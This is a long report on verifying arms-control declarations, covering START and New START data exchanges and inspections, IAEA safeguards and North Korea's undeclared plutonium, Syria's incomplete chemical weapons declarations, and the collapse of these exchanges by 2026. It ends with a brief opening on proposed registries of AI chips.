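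In a separate kind of inspection, inspectors picked a deployed missile and looked at its front section to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the value for its type. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, which led to complaints. After Russian inspectors raised concerns about the Minuteman III, the Americans lifted parts of a screen around the base of the front section. At one team's request, they also loosened the cords on the soft covers, which then draped over the warheads and showed their rough size and shape. By June 1997 the United States thought this should settle the matter, though it maintained that its earlier practice had complied with the treaty.

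Sometimes a list gave the right number of missiles but the wrong location. Russia declared nine truck-mounted missiles in a restricted area at each of two bases, Drovyanaya and Yoshkar-Ola, but it had run short of money to finish the garages there, so it kept the missiles in the bases' maintenance facilities. In August 2000 the United States agreed to inspect them in those facilities for the time being. Whenever it asked to inspect one, the same procedures would apply simultaneously to any garages in the corresponding restricted area. Otherwise Russia could have shown inspectors nine missiles in the maintenance facility while keeping nine more in the garages. The United States said it would review progress on the garages in about two years.

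### Corrections and questions

For some mistakes, one side only had to notify the other. Annex I, which matched the Soviet name for each weapon with the American one, swapped the names of two versions of an old Soviet bomber, the Bison A and Bison B. The US government noticed this while preparing its commentary and informed the Soviet Union.

An accurate declaration could also reveal a problem. The Soviet Union declared that it had 37 fixed test launchers in 1990. This was not a violation at the time, but the treaty allowed only 25 from the day it took effect. The United States could therefore tell from the declaration that the Soviet Union had to destroy 12 before then.

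Errors in the numbers themselves went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which could make technical changes to the memorandum without a formal treaty amendment. An agreement of 23 October 1992, published with the *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, shows what this involved:

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II silo training launchers at Malmstrom Air Force Base | 1 | 0 |
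| US training launchers for the Minuteman II | 4 | 3 |
| All US training launchers | 11 | 10 |
| Soviet spare missiles for rail launchers | 4 | 10 |
| All Soviet spare missiles for mobile launchers | 60 | 66 |

The first three rows correct a single error. The United States had wrongly listed a training launcher in Montana, and the mistake had carried through to two totals. The Soviet correction added six SS-24 missiles, identified in a footnote as the silo-based version.

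The commission's next agreement corrected coordinates. Its text is confidential, but the U.S. Department of Defense lists its title among 55 commission agreements. Another agreement corrected the technical data for the structures that housed rail-borne missiles. The two sides still had to clarify how to measure the height of those structures afterward, and in 1995 Russia confirmed that it should be measured to the highest point.

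At a museum in the Washington Navy Yard, Russian inspectors saw a model of a Poseidon submarine missile that the United States had not listed in Annex I. The model had been on display since 1980. The treaty did not limit displays that existed before the signing, but Annex I was supposed to list them so that nobody would confuse them with later ones. In December 1995 the United States said that it had left the model out inadvertently and would add it at the next update.

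At Kings Bay, a submarine base in Georgia, inspectors asked about a device that might have been an undeclared launcher. The United States answered that the device could neither store nor launch a missile, and that this statement resolved the issue. At Vandenberg in California, the United States redrew the site diagram so that inspectors could visit a launcher that had been outside the boundary. In turn, the Americans dropped their questions about railway tracks missing from the diagram of Russia's Bershet' base, on the understanding that Russia would not keep declared missiles or support equipment there.

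The commission recorded these outcomes in several forms, which let the parties record partial agreement. An agreement could change the text of the memorandum, and a joint statement recorded a common understanding of it. In a coordinated statement, each government read out its own matching text. A government could also make a unilateral statement, which might mean only that it considered the question closed.

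They used this flexibility for missiles that a party still had but could no longer use. In 2002 the United States stated that a silo or submarine missile damaged beyond repair would stay on the list and in the count until it was properly eliminated. Until then, an asterisk beside the total and a footnote with the missile's location would mark it.

Some disagreements lasted. Russia accepted that the Minuteman I was an old type that the United States had to report every six months, but also insisted that the missile was a Minuteman III. The United States noted that the dispute had no practical consequences, because only 26 first stages were left and neither type had a numerical limit when not deployed.

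Russia and the United States disagreed over whether the treaty allowed Russia to keep mobile launchers loaded with training missiles at the Plesetsk test range in northern Russia. Russia held that it could keep them at any declared facility, while the United States held that they had to stay at a training facility. In 1999 the United States said it would not object to 20 of them at Plesetsk, but it withdrew that statement a year later.

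These records are a favorable sample because they contain only what governments were willing to publish. Still, most of the entries concern diagrams, measurements and single items, and none of the corrected figures comes close to the thousands of weapons at issue in the CFE dispute. This is partly because START covered fewer weapons, which were large and distinctive, and because missile silos are much harder than tanks to move beyond the Urals.

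### What the public could see

The rules on publication dated from May 1994, seven months before the treaty took effect. After three months, either side could publish the other's figures from the full lists, including the numbers at each base. The same rule applied to reports of most routine changes and transits. For sensitive movements, such as the departure of a mobile missile for a new base, the side that reported the movement could extend the delay indefinitely.

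Other information stayed confidential. Neither side could publish the coordinates or site diagrams that the other had supplied, messages that listed the identifiers of mobile missiles, or reports of weapons lost in accidents or damaged beyond repair. Neither could publish the original text of any of the other's messages.

Few people saw the detailed figures. The U.S. State Department published the main totals for January 2009 in a fact sheet and offered the complete unclassified data to anyone who asked. The former Soviet states each submitted their own totals, which the department added together to make comparison easier.

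Outside analysts used the base-by-base figures to follow the Russian force from one update to the next, as they did at Teykovo. They could not check the lists as thoroughly as governments could, because they had no diagrams, inspection reports or identifiers. The last lists gave figures for 1 July 2009, and the full versions became public that October. START expired in December, before another update was due.

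## Nuclear and chemical declarations that inspectors found incomplete, 1992 to 2026

START's inspectors expected a count of missiles to match the list exactly. Inspectors at a nuclear plant often cannot expect an exact match, because plutonium moves through it as a liquid or a powder, some sticks to the pipes, and every weighing and chemical analysis has a small error. Even if nobody has stolen anything, the amount on hand at the end of the year will differ slightly from the amount in the books.

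Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons.

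### The material balance

Inspectors draw up a balance for each part of a plant, typically once a year. The formula, from an IAEA glossary quoted in the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, is:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in parentheses is the stock that should be there according to the books, and the closing stock is what people measured. For material made up of separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, the result should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Accelerators would also count as separate items. For bulk material, inspectors expect a nonzero result, so they compare it with the measurement error and with the amount needed for a weapon, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

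Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and has 45 at the end. Then 40 + 800 − 790 − 45 leaves 5 kilograms unaccounted for. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 percent of receipts, or 8 kilograms, a gap of 5 is unremarkable, but someone could still have taken 5 kilograms.

Inspectors have to choose how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they accept one false alarm in twenty balances, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 13.2 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms from this plant then has only a 26 percent chance of setting off the alarm. The chance reaches 95 percent only for a theft of about 26 kilograms, enough for three weapons.

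A smaller plant, or a shorter period between balances, gives better odds:

| Receipts in the period | Standard deviation | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 13.2 kg | 26% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 64% |
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% |

Even if the plant drew up a balance every quarter, a thief who took 2 kilograms a quarter would again have only a 26 percent chance of being detected in each one. The table also assumes that errors shrink in proportion to the amount handled, which is optimistic because a scale's calibration error persists from one quarter to the next. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras, which Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes as working alongside the accounts.

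If a state secretly separates plutonium and omits it from both its recorded receipts and its recorded stock, the material balance shows no discrepancy. In North Korea, inspectors found signs of such plutonium through chemical analysis.

### North Korea's 100 grams

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. It gave the IAEA its first declaration, called the initial report, on 4 May. Until then, the agency had officially known of only a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). The initial report added a working 5-megawatt reactor, a fuel factory and two larger reactors under construction. It also listed a plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex for separating plutonium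 from used reactor fuel, which North Korea called a "radiochemical laboratory".

North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. It said it had done this only once, in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handled freshly purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes what laboratories in Europe and the United States found.

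The wipes showed how long ago the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the plutonium's age. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about e^(0.0485*t*) − 1, or roughly 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had told the truth, all the wipes should have given an age of about two years. Instead, they indicated that plutonium had been separated in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

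The mix of plutonium isotopes was also inconsistent with the declaration. Separated plutonium and the traces left in the waste should have the same isotopic proportions if they came from the same fuel, but the share of plutonium-240 differed between them. The laboratories also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

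In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match". He explained that there should be more waste somewhere to match the plutonium, and more plutonium to match the waste. He added that the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

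North Korea might have processed more fuel from the old research reactor than it had declared, which would have yielded a few tens of grams of plutonium at most. Or it might have removed much more fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor, which would have yielded kilograms. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but warned that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to be caught underestimating.

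In a paper circulated by the United Nations (1995), North Korea said that it had put solution from its early plutonium experiment into the waste tank and had told Blix so in May 1992. Mixing old waste with new could have changed the isotope ratios. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials accepted that such explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account.

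### The request for a special inspection

The missing waste was easier to look for than the missing plutonium. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. Ten kilograms would leave 2,000 cubic meters, enough to fill most of an Olympic swimming pool.

In the fall of 1992 the United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two sites at Yongbyon. The first, beside the research reactor, had the layout of a Soviet-style waste store in early photographs. Workers later covered it with earth, erased the road and planted trees. The second was a building about 150 meters from the separation plant. Trenches, perhaps for pipes, had once connected it to the plant. Early photographs showed two storeys, but later ones showed only the upper storey because workers had piled earth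 around the lower one.

Two IAEA officials had already visited that building on 14 September, after North Korea invited the agency to visit any site, declared or not. They saw a single storey containing military equipment. They had no instruments that could detect a basement, and the agency had not yet seen the photographs.

The agency asked to go back and take samples. It made informal requests for more than two months because Blix thought North Korea would accept a visit more readily than a special inspection. A special inspection is the treaty procedure for going beyond the usual places when a state's information is inadequate, and the agency had never used it for an undeclared site. The agency formally requested one on 9 February 1993. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records North Korea's objections that the sites were military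 and unrelated to its nuclear program, and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. The agency replied that it could not ignore the photographs because its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration.

Its governing board backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in violation of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was to take effect, but it still refused access to the two sites and restricted inspections of the declared ones. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), inspectors who arrived that August left after a week with their work only partly done.

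The remaining evidence was the fuel in the 5-megawatt reactor. North Korea maintained that most of it had been there since 1986, which inspectors could check by measuring rods from chosen positions. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor rapidly and refused to let inspectors select any rods. It offered samples from the storage pond instead, but nobody could tell where in the reactor those rods had been. On 2 June the agency declared that the opportunity to check the claim this way had been lost.

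The United States and North Korea settled the crisis that October with the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactors and its separation plant in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The agreement postponed inspection of the waste sites for at least five years, until the new reactors were well under way. Fischer argues that Washington could accept uncertainty about the plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not further production. NATO had made a similar choice in 1985 when it stopped insisting on agreed troop figures.

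The deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and inspectors never reached the two sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. In November 2026 the agency still had no access, and North Korea had built an extension to its original uranium-enrichment plant, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). Outsiders still do not know how much plutonium was missing from North Korea's initial report in 1992.

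### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia brokered Syria's accession as the alternative. Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, along with its production plants and some unfilled munitions. Other countries took the chemicals away in 2014 and destroyed them, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

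Inspectors could account for what Syria had declared. In 2014, the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to find out what Syria had left out. The team compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews. By the OPCW's count, it raised 26 issues, and Syria resolved seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. One concerned a plant that Syria said had never produced chemical weapons, though evidence collected since 2014 indicated that workers there had made nerve agents or loaded them into weapons. The team asked Syria for the types and quantities of these agents. It also asked about some 2,000 bomb casings that Syria said it had used or converted to conventional weapons.

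Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times. Any one amendment might have been an honest correction, but the pattern looked suspicious because Syria tended to add items after inspectors had found traces of them.

Chemical attacks provided stronger evidence. OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin. (Chlorine is harder to cover in a declaration because states may keep it for uses such as water treatment.) In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks and any chemical weapons it still had, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights.

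The questions then stayed open until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities let the inspectors in, and visits began the following March. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), which covers the period to 23 May, the organization had information about more than 100 locations that might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 declared. Its teams had visited more than 20 locations and thought at least four of them might have belonged on the declaration. Samples from rotting, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

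In early May, twelve and a half years after Syria's first declaration, inspectors visited several undeclared sites in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria. They found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and the UN's disarmament chief called the find a "momentous discovery".

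Syria's new authorities had reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but the cylinders disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The authorities told the OPCW about the loss but had not explained it by May.

In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026), although in May Syria had not yet completed any of the steps demanded in 2020. By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) quotes the head of a Syrian documentation center as saying that the old government had concealed materials and facilities and used shell companies abroad to import ingredients.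 Jeles writes for Syria's state news agency, which has an interest in blaming the previous government, but the OPCW's own finds support the charge of concealment. The state news agency also reported that the OPCW's director-general praised Syria's cooperation on 24 November (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

In March the OPCW (2026) described reassessing the whole of Syria's chemical weapons program from the beginning, with a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions. In May it still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete.

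### How undeclared sites came to light

Inspectors who visited the building at Yongbyon stood above its hidden storey and did not notice it, which shows how little inspectors may learn without outside help. Most undeclared nuclear sites have become known through tips from intelligence agencies. According to Baker, national agencies usually volunteer information, the IAEA combines it with its own more limited sources, and inspectors then investigate the suspect site. The older safeguards system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Its worst failure was in Iraq, which came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments greatly strengthened the system after the 1991 Gulf War exposed that program.

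Later cases were similar. The IAEA learned of a suspected reactor at Dair Alzour in Syria only after Israel had bombed it in September 2007 and the United States had shared its evidence. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and Syria then refused further access. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, according to a resolution of its board (IAEA, 2011). American, British and French intelligence services were already watching Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow when Iran disclosed it in September 2009.

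Relying on tips has drawbacks. An intelligence agency may withhold what it knows to protect a source, and it may be wrong, as American intelligence was about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. The accused state can also dismiss a tip as enemy espionage, as North Korea did. Its objection would have carried more weight if the photographs had been the only evidence, but the laboratories had found the mismatch in the samples by July 1992, before the IAEA received the photographs.

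### Honest corrections and concealed stocks

Blix told the Security Council that errors in declarations were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up. North Korea had already resolved some minor ones. The size of a discrepancy does not reliably show whether it is a mistake or a concealed stock. The plutonium North Korea declared weighed less than an apple, while the Soviet Union left 39 SS-23 missiles off its first list and then destroyed them.

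A useful test of a state's explanation is whether it fits evidence the state did not control. When the United States explained in 1995 that it had forgotten to list a museum missile, no other evidence contradicted it. North Korea's story about the waste tank might have accounted for the waste, but not for glove boxes with traces from three different years. Laboratories supplied that evidence within about two months of the declaration, because North Korea had let inspectors take wipe samples without realizing how much they would show.

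Refusing access is a weaker sign, since governments also have innocent reasons to keep foreigners out of military buildings. The CFE treaty allowed them to refuse a challenge inspection for that reason. The IAEA offered to arrange visits that would protect military secrets, and North Korea's rejection of any such visit made its explanation harder to believe. The landscaping that buried a building's ground floor was stronger evidence of concealment, because a clerical error would not explain it. An American official told Albright that the landscaping dated from shortly before inspections began.

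Assad's government amended Syria's declaration for years and left 19 issues open. Its successor handed over documents, let inspectors interview former weapons experts and reported that cylinders had gone missing, although the loss was embarrassing. Even this honest effort at correction has not produced a complete list after more than a year and a half of visits.

Delay also destroys evidence. In 1994, North Korea's fuel rods lost their value as evidence within a few weeks. Two years later, Blix reported to the UN Security Council (1996) that there had been no progress on preserving the information needed to check the 1992 declaration.

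## New START's serial numbers and the end of both exchanges, 2007 to 2026

The United States and Russia resumed exchanging nuclear data in 2011, fourteen months after START expired. Their new treaty, New START, took effect on 5 February that year and limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads for them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A missile counted as deployed when it was in its launcher. Both sides had seven years to meet these limits.

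The two presidents had asked for verification that was simpler and cheaper than START's, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an official US commentary. The negotiators reduced the number of inspections but asked for more information about each missile.

### A number on every missile and bomber

START required unique identifiers only on missiles built for mobile launchers, as the U.S. State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* specifies. New START required one on every long-range missile and heavy bomber. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each side marked its own weapons, chose the size of the markings, and could never change a number. The number went on the missile's first stage, with a copy on the canister or container that held the missile. For a deployed missile, another copy went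 on or near the launcher, where inspectors could read it.

The identifiers were more useful for missiles in storage than for missiles in silos. Inspectors could read the number on every non-deployed missile at a site, but a number painted beside a silo proves little about the missile inside. New START did not limit the number of non-deployed missiles, and the United States had 507 in March 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the identifiers were meant to reduce concerns about hidden stocks.

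Each side owed its first full list within 45 days of the treaty taking effect. As under START, each side then sent an update every six months, with figures for 1 March and 1 September, and had five days to report most changes in between. For example, if a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed, and that side had to notify the other. Both governments used these messages to keep a shared database current.

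New START dropped START's monitors outside missile factories. Instead, a party had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left the factory, so that the other side could watch for it by satellite. Notice was cheaper than monitoring but a weaker check, because it came from the state that had built the missile.

The format also changed in small ways. The database listed a bomber both at its home base and at the base where it was, so a visiting bomber appeared twice but was counted once. A row of dashes could now mean either "we have none" or "this does not apply to us", which had been marked differently under START.

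The largest change was in the warhead figures. START had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, each side counted the reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) actually loaded on its missiles. Every six months it gave the total for each missile base and submarine base. Bombers still had a fixed number, one warhead each, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on them and an actual count would have been zero.

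For February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *START Counting*. Russia's total under START's counting rules had been 3,906 warheads in mid-2009, and much of the drop probably came from the change in those rules.

### Checking one missile

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight were Type Two inspections, mostly at places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage sites, repair shops and test ranges. A Type One inspection combined the work of START's data inspections, of which there were 15 a year, and its separate warhead inspections.

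Suppose Russia's update for 1 March lists 31 missiles in silos at one base, with 62 warheads. In May a crew takes one missile to the maintenance building, and Russia reports the change within five days. It does not have to report a new warhead total, though the Americans can infer that the total has fallen.

In July the United States gives 32 hours' notice that an inspection team is coming. Within four hours of landing, the team names the base. Within another hour, staff there must stop opening silo doors, starting work on a missile's front section (the part that holds the warheads), and removing missiles or any containers large enough to hold one. Otherwise, staff could rearrange the missiles while the inspectors travel to the base.

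When the team arrives, Russian officers tell it how many warheads are on each of the 30 missiles still in silos, 60 warheads in all. The inspectors pick a missile only after this briefing. They choose the one in silo 14, which the officers said carries two warheads.

At the silo, the inspectors compare their position on a satellite receiver with the coordinates in the database to confirm that they are at the right one. They watch from within 50 meters as the crew opens the door. The crew may take the front section elsewhere for viewing, but the inspectors may look inside the vehicle and the building to check that neither contains a second front section. The Russians may cover the warheads, but must cover each one separately so that a single cover can't hide several.

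The inspectors see three covered objects, and the escorts say that the third is ballast. The inspectors can test this with a neutron detector. The two teams first measure background radiation at least 50 meters from the missile, then take two readings within two meters of the object. If the average of those readings is no higher than a threshold calculated from the background, they record the object as non-nuclear, and the count is two, as stated in the briefing.

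This confirms only one of the 30 figures, but the Russians had to commit themselves to all 30 before they knew which silo the Americans would choose. If the briefing had understated the warheads on six of the missiles, the inspectors would have had a 20 percent chance of picking one of the six. Over ten visits to bases with the same proportion of false figures, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If only one figure in 30 were false, the chance over ten visits would be about 29 percent. The method is therefore good at deterring large-scale cheating but poor at finding a few extra warheads.

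Each side carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. At that pace, the two sides would have made 324 inspections in the nine years before the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them. The Arms Control Association reported that they had also exchanged 24,296 notifications by late summer 2022, which is almost six a day.

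### The converted bombers and submarine tubes

The U.S. State Department published these totals for 1 March 2019:

| | United States | Russia | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 656 | 524 | 700 |
| Warheads | 1,365 | 1,461 | 1,550 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 760 | 800 |

The American total of 800 consisted of 454 launchers for land-based missiles, 280 submarine tubes and 66 nuclear bombers. It left out 41 B-52H bombers that the United States had listed as non-nuclear and 56 submarine tubes, four on each of 14 submarines. The Pentagon had announced in 2014 that it would convert those tubes, according to *New START Treaty*, a timeline by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Including these 97 bombers and tubes would have brought the total to 897.

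Russia refused to accept these conversions, saying it could not confirm that the tubes could no longer launch missiles or that the bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Another count would not have resolved the dispute, because the governments agreed on how many tubes and bombers there were but disagreed about which ones counted, as they had over the Soviet navy's tanks in 1991.

Under the treaty's conversion procedure, the converting side exhibited the first converted item of each type and pointed out how it differed from an unconverted one. Inspectors used those differences to check the other converted items, and later to check that none had been changed back. According to the US commentary, a party would have to report converting an item back to nuclear use. On that reading, a conversion could be reversible as long as inspectors could recognize it. Russia's complaint was serious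 only if its inspectors could not tell a converted tube from a working one.

The United States kept the converted items out of its totals, and Russia still objected but kept exchanging data. When Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, its foreign ministry accused the United States of seriously violating the numerical limits. The State Department called Russia's accusations baseless.

The argument continued after the treaty expired. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for the Russian news site Vesti, quotes Russia's envoy in Geneva as saying that Washington had confirmed it was ready to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons. By then, no treaty prohibited this. If the envoy's account is accurate, it supports Russia's view that the bomber conversions were reversible, but not its charge that the United States had broken the limits.

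### What the public lost

Under START, either government could publish the other's figures for each base after three months. New START let each government publish only three totals for the other side: deployed missiles and bombers, warheads, and all launchers and bombers. Publishing anything more required agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's standing body for questions about data. Coordinates, site diagrams and unique identifiers normally stayed secret under both treaties.

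Each government could publish what it liked about its own forces. The United States broke its totals down by type of weapon and offered more detail on request. The State Department published only the three totals for Russia.

Kristensen had warned of this in *New START Data Exchange* after the first exchange in 2011, when a US official told him that all the exchanged data were classified. Outside analysts could see from START's lists that Teykovo had lost launchers, but they could not have identified the base from New START's totals. The public therefore learned less about Russia's forces under New START, although the two governments told each other more.

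### The end of the CFE lists

Russia suspended the CFE Treaty on 12 December 2007, three days before its next annual list was due. It remained a party for almost sixteen more years, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the suspension a withdrawal.

Russia's main complaint was that NATO members would not ratify the 1999 revision of the treaty until Russia removed its forces from Moldova and Georgia. It also objected that the Baltic states had joined NATO without being covered by the treaty. Neither complaint was about the accuracy of anyone's figures.

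The NATO states kept sending Russia their lists for four years and received none in return. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sending them to Russia but continued the exchange with the other parties. Russia formally left the treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, credits the treaty with eliminating more than 72,000 pieces of equipment and with more than 5,500 inspections over two decades.

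After 2007, NATO governments again had to estimate Russian holdings from satellites and other intelligence. Those methods had proved imprecise in 1990 and 1991, when American estimates of missing Soviet weapons kept shifting. From 2011, Russia no longer received the Western lists, which had given equipment figures for each unit.

### The end of New START's data

New START's inspections stopped before its data exchanges did. The two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic but kept exchanging data and notifications, so for almost three years each government received lists that its inspectors could not check.

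On 8 August 2022 Russia announced that it was suspending inspections, saying that travel restrictions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine kept its own inspectors out of the United States. American officials replied that the restrictions did not prevent Russian inspections, the Arms Control Association reported. The treaty let a party exempt a facility temporarily in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster. But the US commentary records an understanding that such exemptions would be infrequent, and Russia had closed all of its sites to inspection.

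The commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo that November. Russia called off the meeting a day before it was to begin, according to Bugos's *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (2022). In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections.

President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia would suspend its participation. Russia gave formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending data and notifications the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The next update would have given figures for 1 March, the following day.

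The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and took what it described as lawful countermeasures. It withheld its own update for 1 March and, on 1 June, stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers. It still published its totals that May. In *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension*, Teasdale (2023) welcomed the release as a sign of openness.

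Accounts differ on when Russia last sent a full set of figures. Teasdale gives March 2022, and the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* still lists the figures for that month. But the last exchange gave figures for 1 September 2022. TASS's *Russia, US exchanged weapons counts under New START Treaty in September* (2022) reported that October that the Russian foreign ministry had published both sides' totals for that date. A later article by the Arms Control Association also calls the September exchange the latest. Russia's figures had changed between the two dates:

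| Russia | 1 March 2022 | 1 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 526 | 540 |
| Warheads | 1,474 | 1,549 |
| All launchers and bombers | 761 | 759 |

The later date matters because Russia's last declared warhead total was one below the limit, so a single missile carrying two more warheads than declared would have put Russia over it.

### What each side could still see

Both governments could still monitor each other by satellite. In its 2025 report, the State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits during 2024. But it judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. It could not certify that Russia was complying or give figures for Russia's forces.

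American satellites could help find silos, submarines and bombers, but they could not reliably show how many warheads were inside a missile. The six-monthly totals had given the Americans a starting figure for each base, and the notifications had told them when missiles moved in or out of deployment. Inspectors had then checked individual missiles against the numbers given in briefings. The State Department conceded that the totals, notifications and inspections together would not have removed every doubt about the 2024 figure, but it still called them "uniquely valuable" for judging whether Russia was within the limit.

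The report also concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten US national security. A few dozen warheads over the limit would have violated the treaty but hardly changed the balance between two arsenals of about 1,500. The missing data would have mattered much more if the limit had been 100.

Russia lost the same kinds of information about American forces, though it could read what the United States chose to publish. In May 2023 the United States published a set of totals. The 2025 report disclosed that the United States had eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and eight Trident II first stages during 2024. Russian inspectors could not check either disclosure. Russia had said it would keep announcing its missile test launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required.

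In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep observing New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. The offer would not have restored the data exchange or inspections. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet says the United States did not respond, but its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says President Donald Trump turned the offer down. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

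Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable for the talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In December the three countries were still not negotiating arms control, and no treaty required the United States or Russia to send the other a list of its long-range nuclear weapons.

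## What governments and outsiders already record about AI chips, 2023 to 2026

No treaty requires any government to list its AI accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international rules on AI, seven of which include a registry of chip locations.

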